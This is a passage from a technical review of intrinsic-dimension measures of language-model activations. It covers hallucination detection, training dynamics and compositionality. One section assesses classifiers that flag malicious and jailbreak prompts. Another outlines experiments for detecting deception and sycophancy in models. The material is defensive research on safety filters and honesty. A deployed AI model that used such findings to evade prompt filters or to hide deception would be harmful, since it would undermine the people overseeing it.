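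For example, if points are spread evenly along a segment of length 1, a point in the middle or at either end gets an estimate of 1. A point on the same line but 10 units beyond the end gets an estimate of 21, because its distances to the others all lie between 10 and 11. False answers could get high estimates for the same reason, if their activations tend to lie away from most of the cloud. The comparison did not include distance from the cloud's mean, which would be an obvious baseline for checking this.

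Lower noise might explain part of the improvement. If density is constant, the sampling error of a single estimate is about 24 per cent at 20 neighbours, 7 per cent at 200 and 4 per cent at 500. Noise can therefore explain why small neighbourhoods did badly, but it is less likely to explain improvement beyond several hundred neighbours.

Another experiment also suggests that the detector doesn't rely on short distances. Yin and colleagues took each answer's neighbours from a different dataset, so that the detector compared a trivia answer with answers about passages, for example. The scores ranged from 0.724 to 0.765, against 0.745 to 0.763 for neighbours from the same dataset, and were higher in three of the twelve combinations. This is convenient in practice, because the reference answers needn't match the task. But the estimate for a trivia answer can't describe the surface on which the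 trivia answers lie, because the calculation uses no other trivia answers.

One finding suggests that true and false answers differ at short range. Yin and colleagues ran TwoNN, which uses only the two nearest neighbours, on separate sets of true and false answers, and the false answers had the higher dimension. The estimates were 15.45 against 10.10 for TriviaQA and 17.79 against 16.21 for CoQA. Each estimate covers a whole set, so it can't show whether a small neighbourhood would identify individual false answers. A single threshold probably wouldn't work for every dataset either, since the true CoQA answers had a higher dimension than the false TriviaQA answers.

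Repeated endings could contribute to the difference at any scale. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 answers end in the same token. Osman and colleagues' clustering argument implies that each of these answers has 99 neighbours much closer than the rest. An estimate from 500 neighbours would then be low, because the logarithms of the distance ratios would be large. If true answers share endings more often than false ones, as they might where many correct answers are "yes" or "no", the detector would partly measure how common an ending is. Matching true and false answers on their last token would test this.

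### How the answers get their labels

An AUROC is only as reliable as the labels used to compute it. Yin and colleagues labelled an answer true if its ROUGE-L score against the reference answer was at least 0.5. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, then combines the fractions of the answer's words and the reference's words that are in that sequence. If the reference has two words and an answer of n words contains both in order, the score is 4 / (n + 2), so a correct answer of this kind is labelled true only if it has at most six words. If the reference is "James Coburn", the answer "The title role in the Flint films was played by James Coburn" scores 0.29 and is labelled false.

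*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared ROUGE-L and a language-model judge with three people's judgments of 200 answers. The sample deliberately included cases where the two automatic methods disagreed. Agreement with the human judgments was 0.72 for the model and 0.14 for ROUGE-L, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Including the disputed cases makes ROUGE-L's agreement lower than it would be on a random sample, but the gap is large. Simple measures of answer length detected hallucinations about as well as semantic entropy.

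Janiak and colleagues did not list the local-dimension detector among the methods they tested. The closest method they listed was effective rank, a global count of linear directions computed as the exponential of an entropy over singular values. Averaged over three datasets, effective rank scored 0.765 with ROUGE-L labels for both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. With labels from the judge model, it scored 0.638 for Llama and 0.611 for Mistral.

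The local-dimension result in the original study also held with different labels. On Llama-2-7B, Yin and colleagues replaced ROUGE-L with a model that judged whether the reference answer implies the generated one. GeoMLE scored 0.735 on CoQA and 0.781 on TriviaQA without examples, while the best uncertainty method scored 0.671 and 0.758. However, a short reference may not imply the extra details in a long answer, so these labels could also count long answers as false too often. Reporting the AUROC of answer length alone and comparing true and false answers of equal length would show whether length affects this result.

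### Results on newer models

In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran the local-dimension detector as a baseline on the same two newer models. They used five question-answering datasets with 7,405 to 10,000 test questions each, and labelled answers by exact match or, when that failed, with a judge model. On TriviaQA, where GeoMLE had scored 0.771 for Llama-2-7B, the detector scored 0.499 for the newer Llama and 0.497 for Mistral.

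The Llama model often kept writing after it had answered, repeating itself or drifting to another subject. Wang and colleagues therefore also ran every method on the first sentence of each answer alone. The table gives average AUROCs over the five datasets:

| Detector | Llama, whole answer | Llama, first sentence | Mistral, whole answer | Mistral, first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local dimension | 0.530 | 0.584 | 0.558 | 0.563 |
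| Semantic entropy | 0.531 | 0.749 | 0.656 | 0.658 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.582 | 0.764 | 0.674 | 0.756 |
| Trained probe | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.853 | 0.869 |

On Llama's full answers, semantic entropy scored as badly as local dimension, so rambling seems to have hurt both. But cutting the answers to one sentence raised semantic entropy's score by more than 0.2 and local dimension's by only 0.05, so rambling can't be the main reason local dimension scored low.

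The layer rule may be part of the problem. It selects the layer just after the highest total dimension, which worked when dimension peaked in the middle of the network. In the newer models, Wang and colleagues often found a second, higher peak near the output, which could make the rule select a layer where detection is poor. They report a relatively large gap between the detector's scores at the chosen layer and at its best layer, so a better rule might recover some of the lost performance.

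The labels, prompts and models also changed between the two studies, and the description of the baseline gives no neighbourhood size. Running the detector on Llama-2 with a judge model's labels would show whether the original result depended on its labels. Until then, the later test shows only that the method doesn't transfer reliably to new models.

On TriviaQA, with the same two models and a judge model's labels, effective rank, a global measure, scored 0.660 and 0.645 in Janiak and colleagues' study, well above the local-dimension detector in the later study. The two studies used different prompts and question samples, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it gives no sign that the local measure works better.

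### Dimension as a guide to the right layer

The trained probe in the table is a small neural network that learns from 9,000 labelled answers to recognise false ones in the activations of one layer. Wang and colleagues use dimension only to choose the layer. They compute one TwoNN estimate per layer over the whole dataset and look for the first peak. They ignore any peak after which dimension keeps rising over a fixed number of layers, usually seven.

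On whole answers, choosing the highest peak gave average scores of 0.684 for Llama and 0.807 for Mistral, lower than the 0.725 and 0.853 from choosing the first peak. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first peak marks abstract meaning, while the later peak reflects wording as the model prepares its next token. Osman and colleagues showed that a late peak can also come from the mix of final words in the sample, which would be another reason not to trust it.

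Choosing a layer by the first peak in dimension had little advantage over a simpler rule, which is to train a probe at every layer and keep the layer whose probe has the lowest error on held-out labels. The simpler rule scored 0.725 and 0.846 on the question-answering datasets. The first-peak rule examined all 32 layers in 10 seconds, compared with 30 for the simpler rule. It also did better on two summarisation datasets, where the first-peak rule averaged 0.608 and the simpler rule 0.591 with Llama, and 0.771 and 0.712 with Mistral.

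It is also unclear whether choosing the layer requires a small-scale estimate. Choosing the layer with the highest effective rank gave 0.686 for Llama, almost the same as choosing the one with the highest TwoNN estimate, but only 0.739 for Mistral. A fair comparison with the best-performing rule would also need to test the layer at the first peak in effective rank.

A broader comparison also favours methods that learn from labels. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) evaluated 22 detectors on six collections of answers. In four of the collections, the prompt contained both a correct and a false answer, and a baseline that looked only at wording scored up to 0.98. They therefore give more weight to the two collections of freely generated answers. On one of these, two trained probes scored about 0.91, while every label-free method was near chance. On the other, all the detectors scored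 between 0.43 and 0.57. Each of these two collections had only 500 answers, 100 of them held out. A useless detector could easily score 0.6 on 100 answers, so small differences from chance are hard to detect.

One of the two successful probes was SAPLMA, which had averaged 0.61 to 0.62 in Yin and colleagues' study. They took that low score as a sign that dimension works where directions separating true from false answers are hard to find. The later results suggest that their probe performed worse than probes of this kind can.

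### When correct answers have the higher dimension

Correct answers can have a higher dimension than false ones. In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) studied Huginn-3.5B, a language model that updates a set of hidden vectors, by default 32 times, before it writes an answer. After each update, they used TwoNN to estimate the dimension of the vectors for all the tokens of one answer. On school arithmetic and Python programming problems, the correct answers had the higher dimension, and the difference became clearer in later updates.

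This is compatible with the Llama-2 result because the two studies used different point clouds. Yin and colleagues measured how one answer lies among many others, while Du and colleagues measured how the tokens within one answer vary. Shuffling text has opposite effects on the two kinds of cloud, so the relationship between dimension and correctness could also reverse.

Problem difficulty and answer length might also contribute. More of the correct answers come from easy problems, and an answer's length determines the number of points in its cloud. Comparing correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem, cut to the same length, would control for both.

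Two global measures in the same study also disagreed. Correct answers had higher von Neumann entropy but lower effective rank. Both are entropies calculated from the singular values of the same matrix, but the von Neumann version squares the values first, which gives minor directions less weight. Du and colleagues also trained a classifier on the full hidden vectors, without using dimension estimates. It reached an AUROC of nearly 1.0 on the arithmetic problems and about 0.8 on the programming problems.

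Errors also go with higher dimension in diffusion models, which generate data such as images by removing noise step by step. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) estimates dimension from the model's own denoising error instead of from neighbour distances. The estimate can be used to filter out hallucinated samples, but how well it works depends heavily on using a small enough amount of noise, which corresponds to a small scale. This is direct evidence that short distances matter in diffusion models, and the Llama-2 study has no equivalent.

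### Dimension and surprisal within a prompt

Viswanathan and colleagues correlated each prompt's intrinsic dimension with its average surprisal, the mean negative log-probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Across 2,244 prompts of 1,024 tokens, the correlation was positive from the early layers onwards in all four models. For OPT-6.7B, the rank correlation was 0.69 using TwoNN and 0.73 using GRIDE at the fourth and eighth neighbours.

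They explain the link in three steps:

1. A linear map turns the last layer's activations into logits, the scores from which the model computes next-token probabilities. The dimension of the logits should therefore follow that of the activations, and in Llama the two correlate at 0.98.
2. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides them by their sum to get probabilities. If the logits vary in more directions, the predictions should be less certain on average, which means higher entropy. In Llama, logit dimension and entropy correlate at 0.6.
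3. Entropy is the surprisal that the model's own probabilities lead one to expect. Over many tokens, the average entropy and the average surprisal should be almost equal, and in Llama they are.

The link between dimension and entropy is the weakest part of this argument. The supporting calculation covers only a toy case, in which predictions are spread evenly over all possible distributions and the average entropy rises from 1.93 for 10 outcomes to 2.60 for 20. Real predictions needn't behave this way, because rescaling the logits changes entropy without changing dimension. Two tokens with logits 2 and 0 have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 and an entropy of 0.37. Multiplying the logits by 5 lowers the entropy to 0.0005. It also multiplies every distance in the cloud by 5, so the distance ratios and the estimated dimension stay the same.

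The shuffling experiments fit the observed correlation, since shuffled text is harder to predict. Viswanathan and colleagues cut one randomly chosen prompt into 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 blocks and put the blocks in random order. The peak in dimension rose as the blocks got smaller. Across all 2,244 prompts, they compared only the original order with a full shuffle, and the shuffled versions had a higher peak on average. When they instead replaced words with random ones, the dimension had already risen with 10 per cent of words replaced and typically levelled off at 40 to 60 per cent.

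Among ordinary prompts, the kind of text could produce some of the correlation between dimension and surprisal. The prompts come from a collection with 22 sources, including research papers and computer code. If one source is repetitive and easy to predict, its prompts may have low dimension because tokens repeat and low surprisal because the text is predictable. Calculating the correlation within each source would show how much of it remains.

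### Separating malicious from harmless prompts

Viswanathan and colleagues also used dimension to recognise malicious prompts before a model responds. They ran each prompt through Llama 3 8B, computed one GRIDE estimate per layer, and trained a logistic regression on the estimates. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on entropy. To compute the entropy, they used the Tuned Lens, a set of trained maps that turn each layer's activations into a next-token prediction, and averaged the entropy of those predictions over the prompt.

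Both classifiers were tested first on three public datasets, with 3,000 malicious and 3,000 benign prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens, and then on groups of shorter prompts. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Dataset | Dimension, 500–1,000 tokens | Entropy, 500–1,000 tokens | Dimension, 100–500 tokens | Entropy, 100–500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MALICIOUS | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.79–0.91 | 0.97–0.98 |
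| JAILBREAK | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.59–0.68 | 0.88–0.98 |
| ATTACK | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.88–0.89 | 0.96–0.97 |

Two existing safety filters, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, reached only 0.52 to 0.80 on the longer prompts. The comparison favours the new classifiers because they were trained on 80 per cent of the same dataset, while the filters used their own general definitions of unsafe content.

Neither dimension nor entropy was consistently more accurate. On longer prompts, entropy was more accurate on two datasets, but dimension was much more accurate on JAILBREAK. On shorter prompts, entropy was more accurate on every dataset, including JAILBREAK. On prompts of 500 to 600 tokens, dimension led by 0.97 to 0.92 on MALICIOUS and by 0.97 to 0.88 on ATTACK. These reversals within the same datasets suggest that both classifiers are sensitive to which prompts are in the sample.

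Viswanathan and colleagues call dimension and Tuned Lens entropy complementary. In Llama, the two correlate at about −0.5 around layer 20 and become positively correlated only in the late layers, so one doesn't simply duplicate the other. But the researchers did not train a classifier on both signals, which would directly test whether adding dimension improves on entropy alone.

Prompt length is another possible explanation. Prompts in the main test could have from 500 to 1,000 tokens, and a dimension estimate changes with the number of points. If malicious prompts tended to be longer or shorter than benign ones, the classifier could have relied on that difference. The groups of shorter prompts each span only 100 tokens, so length can vary less within them. Accuracy on JAILBREAK was much lower in these groups, but that could also be because estimates from short prompts are less reliable.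 Testing a classifier that uses only the token count would help distinguish these explanations.

The datasets may also differ in topic and style. The ATTACK collection contained only malicious prompts, so Viswanathan and colleagues took the benign ones from the Pile. A classifier could therefore succeed by separating chatbot instructions from articles and code. Repeated words could also help it. If a token occurs at least five times in a prompt, its four nearest neighbours can all be copies of itself, so an estimate that uses those neighbours partly depends on how repetitive the prompt is.

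A classifier trained on one dataset often worked on another, particularly when the training data were MALICIOUS or ATTACK, which counts against this concern. It can't have relied only on peculiarities of a single dataset, though it could still have relied on a style that malicious prompts share across datasets. To test this, one could train a classifier on length, word counts and entropy, then see whether adding the dimension estimates improves accuracy on a dataset left out of training. Adding the participation ratio instead would show whether a global measure improves accuracy as much.

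Even 90 per cent accuracy would be too low for a filter used on its own. If one prompt in 1,000 is malicious and the classifier correctly labels 90 per cent of both malicious and harmless prompts, more than 99 per cent of its warnings will be false alarms.

### What these tests measure about behaviour

Behavioural alignment includes honesty and refusing harmful requests. Detecting false answers is related to honesty, but a model can give a false answer because its training didn't supply the right one. None of the datasets used with Llama-2 separates such errors from deception.

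A test for deception would start with questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. The experimenter would then ask the same questions under a prompt that rewards a false answer, and compare the true and false replies. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, the second prompt could include a user's mistaken opinion. Because extra text in a prompt changes the activations even when the answer doesn't change, the test would need a control group of questions that the model still answers correctly under the second prompt.

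Similarly, the dimension of a prompt's activations can't show whether the model will refuse on a given run. Because a model's replies involve random sampling, it may refuse a prompt on one run and comply on the next, even though the prompt's activations are the same both times. A study of refusal would have to estimate dimension on the tokens of the reply and compare refusals with compliant answers to the same prompts.

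## Predicting generalisation and the effects of training

When researchers fine-tune a language model on one narrow task, its local dimension on that task's text usually falls as performance improves. In broader training, dimension has sometimes risen with performance. The main study of fine-tuning, *Less is More*, did not measure global dimension in any of its four training experiments, so it can't show that local dimension predicts better than global dimension. The most direct comparison in language models comes from a study of pretraining, in which neighbour-based and linear dimension responded differently to word order but both changed sharply at about the same point in training.

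### Fine-tuning on one kind of text

In its first experiment, *Less is More* fine-tuned RoBERTa on 10,000 examples from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations between people about tasks such as booking a hotel. Training lasted five epochs, or passes through the data, and in each pass the model predicted the 15 per cent of tokens that were hidden from it. The researchers then ran localised TwoNN on last-layer activations from the original and fine-tuned models, using text that was not used in fine-tuning.

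After fine-tuning, local dimension fell markedly on the MultiWOZ conversations but hardly changed on the other text. The standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the two models' means divided by the spread of the estimates, was 1.19 on MultiWOZ, 0.08 on Reddit comments about Tesla and 0.10 on Wikipedia. If the estimates were normally distributed with equal spread, a random token from the fine-tuned model would have a lower dimension than a random token from the original about 80 per cent of the time on MultiWOZ, and about 52 or 53 per cent of the time on the other two sources. The spread is between tokens, so these figures don't measure how much the result would vary if someone repeated the fine-tuning.

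The fall was about the same on the training, validation and test parts of MultiWOZ, so the model had adapted to this kind of conversation and not only to its training examples. *Less is More* suggests using such shifts to check whether evaluation data overlap with fine-tuning data. But unseen conversations show the same shift, so it can indicate only that a text resembles the fine-tuning data, not that the model trained on it.

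The fall in dimension on the fine-tuning data appeared at every layer and was largest in the middle and last layers. The effect also appeared in GPT-2-medium, an autoregressive model, after 1,200 batches of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on MultiWOZ shifted the dimension on MultiWOZ but hardly changed it on Wikipedia and Reddit. Fine-tuning it on Wikipedia lowered the dimension on Wikipedia but raised it on MultiWOZ and Reddit.

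This experiment shows an effect of training, but it compares only two models, from before and after fine-tuning, and doesn't test whether dimension predicts performance. It also doesn't show whether the effect is local. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of conversations might concentrate the variance of all the activations in fewer directions, in which case the participation ratio would fall too. It might instead pull activations of the same word closer together. Computing the same-word fraction before and after fine-tuning would test the second possibility.

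### Grokking in modular addition

Grokking is delayed generalisation. A model first learns its training examples almost perfectly while failing on new ones, and much later begins to get the new ones right. Researchers usually study it on small arithmetic problems, because they can list every possible example.

*Less is More* used addition modulo 197, in which you subtract 197 from any sum of 197 or more. For example, 155 + 88 = 243, so the answer is 243 − 197 = 46. There are 197², or 38,809, such problems. The researchers trained tiny transformers, with two layers and 128 coordinates per activation, on seven different shares of the problems, between 10 and 50 per cent. They used five random seeds for each share and plotted the results over 60,000 batches.

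Training accuracy quickly became almost perfect in every case, so it couldn't show which models would generalise. Models trained on at least 25 per cent of the problems eventually solved nearly all the new ones, while those trained on 10 or 15 per cent did not. In all settings, mean local dimension on the training problems rose over the first few thousand steps. It then fell in the models that generalised and stayed mostly flat in the others. Sample size can't explain the difference, because even the smallest training set supplied enough activations for the full cloud of 3,000.

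The paper says that local dimension predicts grokking, but it also reports that the drop in dimension coincides with the start of the rise in validation accuracy. This held for individual seeds, even though the timing varied greatly between them. The drop is therefore a sign that generalisation has begun rather than an advance warning, though it could still be useful to someone who has no held-out problems. To test whether dimension falls first, the researchers could record for each of the 35 runs when dimension has fallen 10 per cent from its peak and when validation accuracy first exceeds a fixed threshold. Dimension would count as a predictor if it led in nearly every run and never fell in a run that failed to generalise.

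The estimated dimension may drop because activations cluster by answer. In a model that reads from left to right, activations at the first number and the operation sign depend only on the first number, so each position has just 197 distinct activations. Removing duplicates leaves nearly all the points at the second number and the equals sign, in roughly equal shares. A cloud of 3,000 points then has about 1,500 from the equals sign, or seven or eight for each of the 197 possible answers. If a model that has learned to add places problems with the same answer close together, an activation's two nearest neighbours will often share its answer. This clustering could lower the estimate without any smooth surface losing a dimension. Estimating dimension separately at the equals sign, and comparing clouds with and without matched answers, would help to test this explanation.

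### Convergence and overfitting

The other two experiments follow models through ordinary supervised training. One uses TripPy-R, a dialogue state tracking system, which keeps an up-to-date record of what a user has asked for. *Less is More* trained it on MultiWOZ for 20 epochs with six random seeds, and measured local dimension in the RoBERTa-based part of the system. The main score was joint goal accuracy, the share of conversation turns at which the whole record is correct.

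Validation loss, computed on held-out conversations, was lowest after about 7,500 batches. Stopping training then would have been too early, because joint goal accuracy was still improving and local dimension was still falling. Dimension levelled off after roughly 25,000 batches, at about the same time as accuracy on the validation and test data. In longer runs of 50 epochs, dimension levelled off after about 20 epochs.

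Here too, the dimension changes with the outcome rather than before it. One alternative explanation is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. A linear schedule usually reduces it to zero by the end of training, so almost any property of the model will eventually level off. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation in the 50-epoch runs, because such a schedule would still have the learning rate at about 60 per cent of its peak at epoch 20. Training loss is a more demanding comparison, since it also kept falling after the validation loss had reached its minimum and also needs no held-out labels. Local dimension would add something only if it showed when to stop training more accurately than the training loss does.

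In the last experiment, the researchers trained a classifier built on BERT to assign one of seven emotions to each line of dialogue. Training loss can't be used to detect overfitting here, because it fell throughout, even as the model fitted its training examples at the expense of new ones. The researchers ran eight epochs with each of four seeds and measured local dimension after every epoch. Mean local dimension was 9.94 in the original BERT, fell to about 7.25 after the first epoch, and then rose to about 8.

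Validation loss rose strongly after the first epoch, so it and local dimension were lowest at the same measurement. Two accuracy scores, both of which exclude the "neutral" label, peaked later. The weighted F1 score, in which common emotions count for more, declined from the end of the second epoch, while the macro F1 score, in which every emotion counts equally, improved until about the third. The rise in dimension would have been visible at the end of the second epoch, one epoch before the fall in weighted F1. This is the only one of the four experiments in which dimension may have risen before the outcome worsened, and the rise in validation loss was visible just as early. Stopping at the lowest dimension would also have been too early for someone who cared about rare emotions.

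The two supervised experiments are hard to turn into a single rule. In both, validation loss began to rise while some measure of accuracy was still improving. Dimension kept falling as accuracy improved in the dialogue tracker, but rose with the loss in the emotion classifier. Without labels, an engineer wouldn't know whether a change in dimension reflected accuracy or loss.

### What the sensitivity checks cover

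*Less is More* varied the number of texts and tokens, the size of the neighbourhood and the random sample. The mean estimate settled as the number of texts grew from 2,000 to 16,000. Larger neighbourhoods narrowed the spread between tokens. Hiding each token from the model before recording its activation made little difference, and the median was near 7 either way.

These checks all used the original RoBERTa, so they show that the estimate for one untuned model is repeatable, but not that the fall after fine-tuning would be the same with other neighbourhood sizes. For grokking, however, the researchers say that other reasonable settings gave similar behaviour. Repeating the main comparison over a range of token samples and neighbourhoods would show whether the change depends on distance, as the claim about local dimension requires.

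The study compared whole-cloud and local estimates only in its noise test, where both rose with the noise. That result gives no reason to expect them to diverge during training. Computing whole-cloud TwoNN at each checkpoint would take almost no extra computation, because the algorithm has already found every point's nearest neighbours. The participation ratio and the von Neumann entropy would be even more informative, since they don't depend on short distances.

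### Instruction tuning and a rising dimension

*Less is More* concludes from these experiments that, as a practical rule, drops in mean local dimension tend to accompany and predict better performance. An earlier experiment by Yin and colleagues doesn't fit this rule. When they trained Llama-2-7B for 3,000 steps to follow written instructions, its local dimension and accuracy rose together.

Several differences could explain the conflict. Yin and colleagues' neighbourhoods cover half of a cloud of last-token activations, while *Less is More* uses short distances between pooled tokens. Dimension could rise over the wide neighbourhoods because the model has learned to spread different inputs farther apart, and still fall at short distances. The training also differs, since instruction tuning usually covers many kinds of request, while MultiWOZ covers one kind of conversation. A model may need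 to keep more distinctions when it has more tasks to perform.

A fine-tuning experiment could separate these explanations. The experimenter would save checkpoints during both narrow and broad training, then compute both estimators on both kinds of cloud at every checkpoint. If dimension fell under narrow training and rose under broad training with both estimators, the breadth of the task would be the likely cause. If the direction depended on the estimator, the practical rule would hold only for dimension as *Less is More* measures it.

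### Word order and meaning during pretraining

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, compared neighbour-based and linear dimension on the same activations. They were studying compositionality, the way language builds sentence meanings from word meanings and the rules for combining them. They asked whether the dimension of a model's activations reflects how freely the words in a dataset combine.

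The researchers generated 17-word sentences from a fixed template. Each slot for a noun, verb or adjective had its own list of 50 words, so a sentence might describe what a good American teacher does to a big smooth red dog. In the freest version, they chose each word independently, which they count as 12 degrees of freedom. In other versions, they chose neighbouring words together in fixed groups of two, three or four. With groups of three, "strong Thai doctor" and "calm French teacher" can occur, but "strong French doctor" can't. Groups of four leave three degrees of freedom without changing how often each word appears. The researchers also made a copy of each dataset with the words of every sentence in random order.

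The researchers tested seven sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, as well as Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They took last-token activations at every layer for five samples of 10,000 sentences from each dataset. They measured neighbour-based dimension with TwoNN, and linear dimension as the number of principal components needed to explain 99 per cent of the variance. To measure a dataset's surface complexity, they used its file size after compression with gzip, since more varied word sequences compress less.

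| Comparison | TwoNN | Principal components |
|---|---|---|
| More independent word choices | Higher | Higher |
| Shuffled instead of intact sentences | Lower | Higher |
| 1,000 more coordinates per activation (Pythia, freest sentences) | About 2 higher, not significant | About 460 higher |
| Rank correlation with compressed size, nine models | −0.36 to 0.05 | 0.86 to 1.00 in seven models, 0.47 and −0.50 in the others |
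| Around training step 1,000 (three Pythia models) | Sharp change | Sharp change |

Linear dimension and TwoNN differ most clearly when a dataset is shuffled, which makes it harder to compress but removes the meaning of its sentences. Lee and colleagues conclude that linear dimension reflects form, the surface variety of word sequences, while TwoNN reflects meaning.

Some of their other results make this division less clear. When they combined datasets with sentences of different lengths, TwoNN correlated with compressed size at 0.5 to 0.6 in three Pythia models, so it wasn't independent of surface complexity. The linear count still correlated more strongly, at 0.9 or more. The appendix also gives different correlations from the main text for what appear to be the same 17-word sentences. The TwoNN correlation for Pythia-6.9b is 0.48 in the appendix and 0.01 in the main text.

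Shuffling may have its effect partly because it changes which word comes last. In the intact datasets, the last word is always one of 50 jobs, so each job ends about 200 of the 10,000 sentences. After shuffling, any of a sentence's 17 words can come last. About a quarter of the sentences end in "the" or "then", and most other words end only about 12 sentences each. Osman and colleagues found that when an activation's nearest neighbours share its last word, having fewer samples per word lowers the estimated dimension. More varied last words probably also add linear directions. Both effects would change the measures in the directions Lee and colleagues observed, even if sentence meaning played no role.

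This can't be the whole explanation, because Cheng and colleagues also found that shuffling lowered neighbour-based dimension in natural text, where passages could already end in any word before shuffling. Shuffling only the words before the last one would show how much of the effect remains.

### Did the measures change at different times?

Lee and colleagues repeated the measurements on training checkpoints from three sizes of Pythia. TwoNN estimates fell sharply shortly before step 1,000, then diverged between layers. Scores on tests of science knowledge, reading and common sense began to rise at about the same step. Lee and colleagues cite similar work on BERT by Angelica Chen and colleagues, who found that dimension changed as the model acquired more advanced language skills.

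The number of principal components also changed sharply at around step 1,000, both on the artificial sentences and on ordinary text from the Pile, so someone tracking either that number or TwoNN would have noticed a change. The change in TwoNN also appeared on shuffled sentences, so it isn't specific to meaningful text. The three models belong to one family and were trained on the same text collection, so their results are closer to one observation than to three.

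TwoNN and the linear count did differ in a finer comparison. Early in training, TwoNN was clearly higher for the freest shuffled sentences than for the most restricted ones. This gap nearly vanished at around step 1,000, while the gap for intact sentences eventually settled at about 25. The linear count showed no such transition. Lee and colleagues take the transition as a sign that the models had begun to extract meaning, which shuffled sentences don't have. The sentences were the same at every checkpoint, so a change in the last words can't explain the timing. This is the best evidence from language-model training that a neighbour-based measure can detect something that a linear one misses. However, it concerns a difference between specially constructed datasets, not a forecast of model performance.

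The choice of linear measure also affected the results. Lee and colleagues computed the participation ratio but didn't interpret it because it was lower than the TwoNN estimate. They reasoned that a flat space containing the activations must have at least as many dimensions as the activations themselves. That is true of the number of directions needed to contain the activations, but the participation ratio gives almost no weight to directions with little variance, so it can be lower. Without it, the contrast between form and meaning rests on one linear measure.

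In the middle layers of Pythia-160m, that measure gave fewer than 50 components for shuffled text, which is why this model has the negative correlation in the table. Lee and colleagues traced this low count to a few coordinates with extremely large values, which accounted for most of the variance. Raising the variance threshold from 99 to 99.9 per cent reduced the effect.

### Why linear does not simply mean global

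Comparing TwoNN with principal components changes both the distance and the treatment of curvature, so a disagreement between them could come from either or both. Measures exist for the other combinations:

| | Straight directions only | Allows for curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Short distances | Principal components among a point's nearest neighbours | TwoNN |
| Long distances | Principal components of the whole cloud | GRIDE with distant neighbours |

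Measures in the same row of this table differ in how they treat curvature, and measures in the same column differ in the distance they cover. If GRIDE with distant neighbours gave the same results as TwoNN in the shuffling experiment, distance would not explain the contrast with principal components. If principal components within small neighbourhoods gave the same results as TwoNN, curvature over long distances would be a more likely explanation. These tests have limited power in high dimensions, because a point's near and distant neighbours may be almost equally far away. TwoNN gives one number per layer, so none of these results show that differences between individual activations matter.

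Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, found a similar gap within single texts. They treated the tokens of each text as a cloud of points and estimated its persistent homology dimension at around 10. This dimension correlated most strongly with the share of variance explained by the first k principal components when k was about 60, which they take to suggest a linear dimension of about 60 and a strongly curved surface. But this value of k isn't a direct measurement of linear dimension. Even for a flat cloud, a neighbour-based estimate can be lower than the number of components, because the variance may be uneven and the estimators underestimate high dimensions.

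Their results also count against treating neighbour-based dimension as a general measure of meaning. Among texts of more than 150 tokens, those that compressed less tended to have higher dimension, with a correlation above 0.3. Texts with more varied vocabulary and less repetition also tended to have higher dimension. Changes that destroyed a text's meaning but kept its pattern of repetition had little effect on the estimate. Both these findings and those of Lee and colleagues can be right, because each cloud here contains the tokens of one text, whereas Lee and colleagues used the last tokens of many sentences. The link between TwoNN and meaning may hold only for clouds of last tokens.

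### Grammar, answers and reasoning in trained models

If TwoNN estimates reflect structure rather than surface variety, they should differ between sentences that use nearly the same words in different grammatical relationships. Baroni and colleagues tested this in six trained models. They compared sentences such as "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" with versions that replace "and" with "that", which makes the second clause part of what the blacksmith is babbling. Every sentence ended in a word of the same form, such as "doubting", to avoid the difference in last words that shuffling creates.

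The versions with "that" had a higher dimension in all six models. The difference usually appeared just before or during each model's peak on ordinary text and lasted through the remaining layers. The researchers also compared "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" with the easier "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting". The harder version had the higher dimension at first, but the difference disappeared after the peak and reversed in four models. Sentences with an ambiguous clause had a slightly higher dimension than unambiguous ones at most layers.

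Baroni and colleagues also removed one layer at a time and checked whether the model still predicted the same next token. In four of the six models, removing a layer near the peak was especially disruptive for the "and" and "that" sentences. This suggests that those layers matter for sentence structure, but it doesn't show that their dimension does. The main analysis used only one measure of dimension, so the study can't show whether a linear measure would miss these contrasts. Surprisal might also capture them, because it was higher for the more complex version of each contrast in every model.

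In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) studied 28 openly available models answering multiple-choice questions. They used MLE, TwoNN and GRIDE to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the activation from which each model produces its answer letter. They then converted activations from the middle layers into next-token predictions to find the layer where confident predictions begin. In most models, dimension rose, peaked at or slightly before that layer, and then fell. The pattern was clearest in the output of each layer's feed-forward block, before it is added to the running activation.

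A fall in dimension after the peak could mean only that the model has narrowed its output to a few letters. The fall would then happen whether the chosen letter was right or wrong, and couldn't by itself identify correct answers. Joshi and colleagues also found that in larger models, dimension tended to peak earlier and end lower. Larger models usually answer more accurately, so final dimension and accuracy could be negatively correlated across models even if dimension didn't help predict accuracy once model size was known. Their three estimators all use distances between neighbouring points, so even TwoNN, which they call "global", can't provide the global estimate for a comparison with local ones.

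In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Shen and colleagues recorded an activation at each step as a model wrote out its solutions to school mathematics problems. They ran the MLE on these activations and averaged over points with MacKay and Ghahramani's correction. Dimension fell in the middle layers, where other studies had found a peak. The main analysis used Qwen3-8B, and four other models showed the same general pattern.

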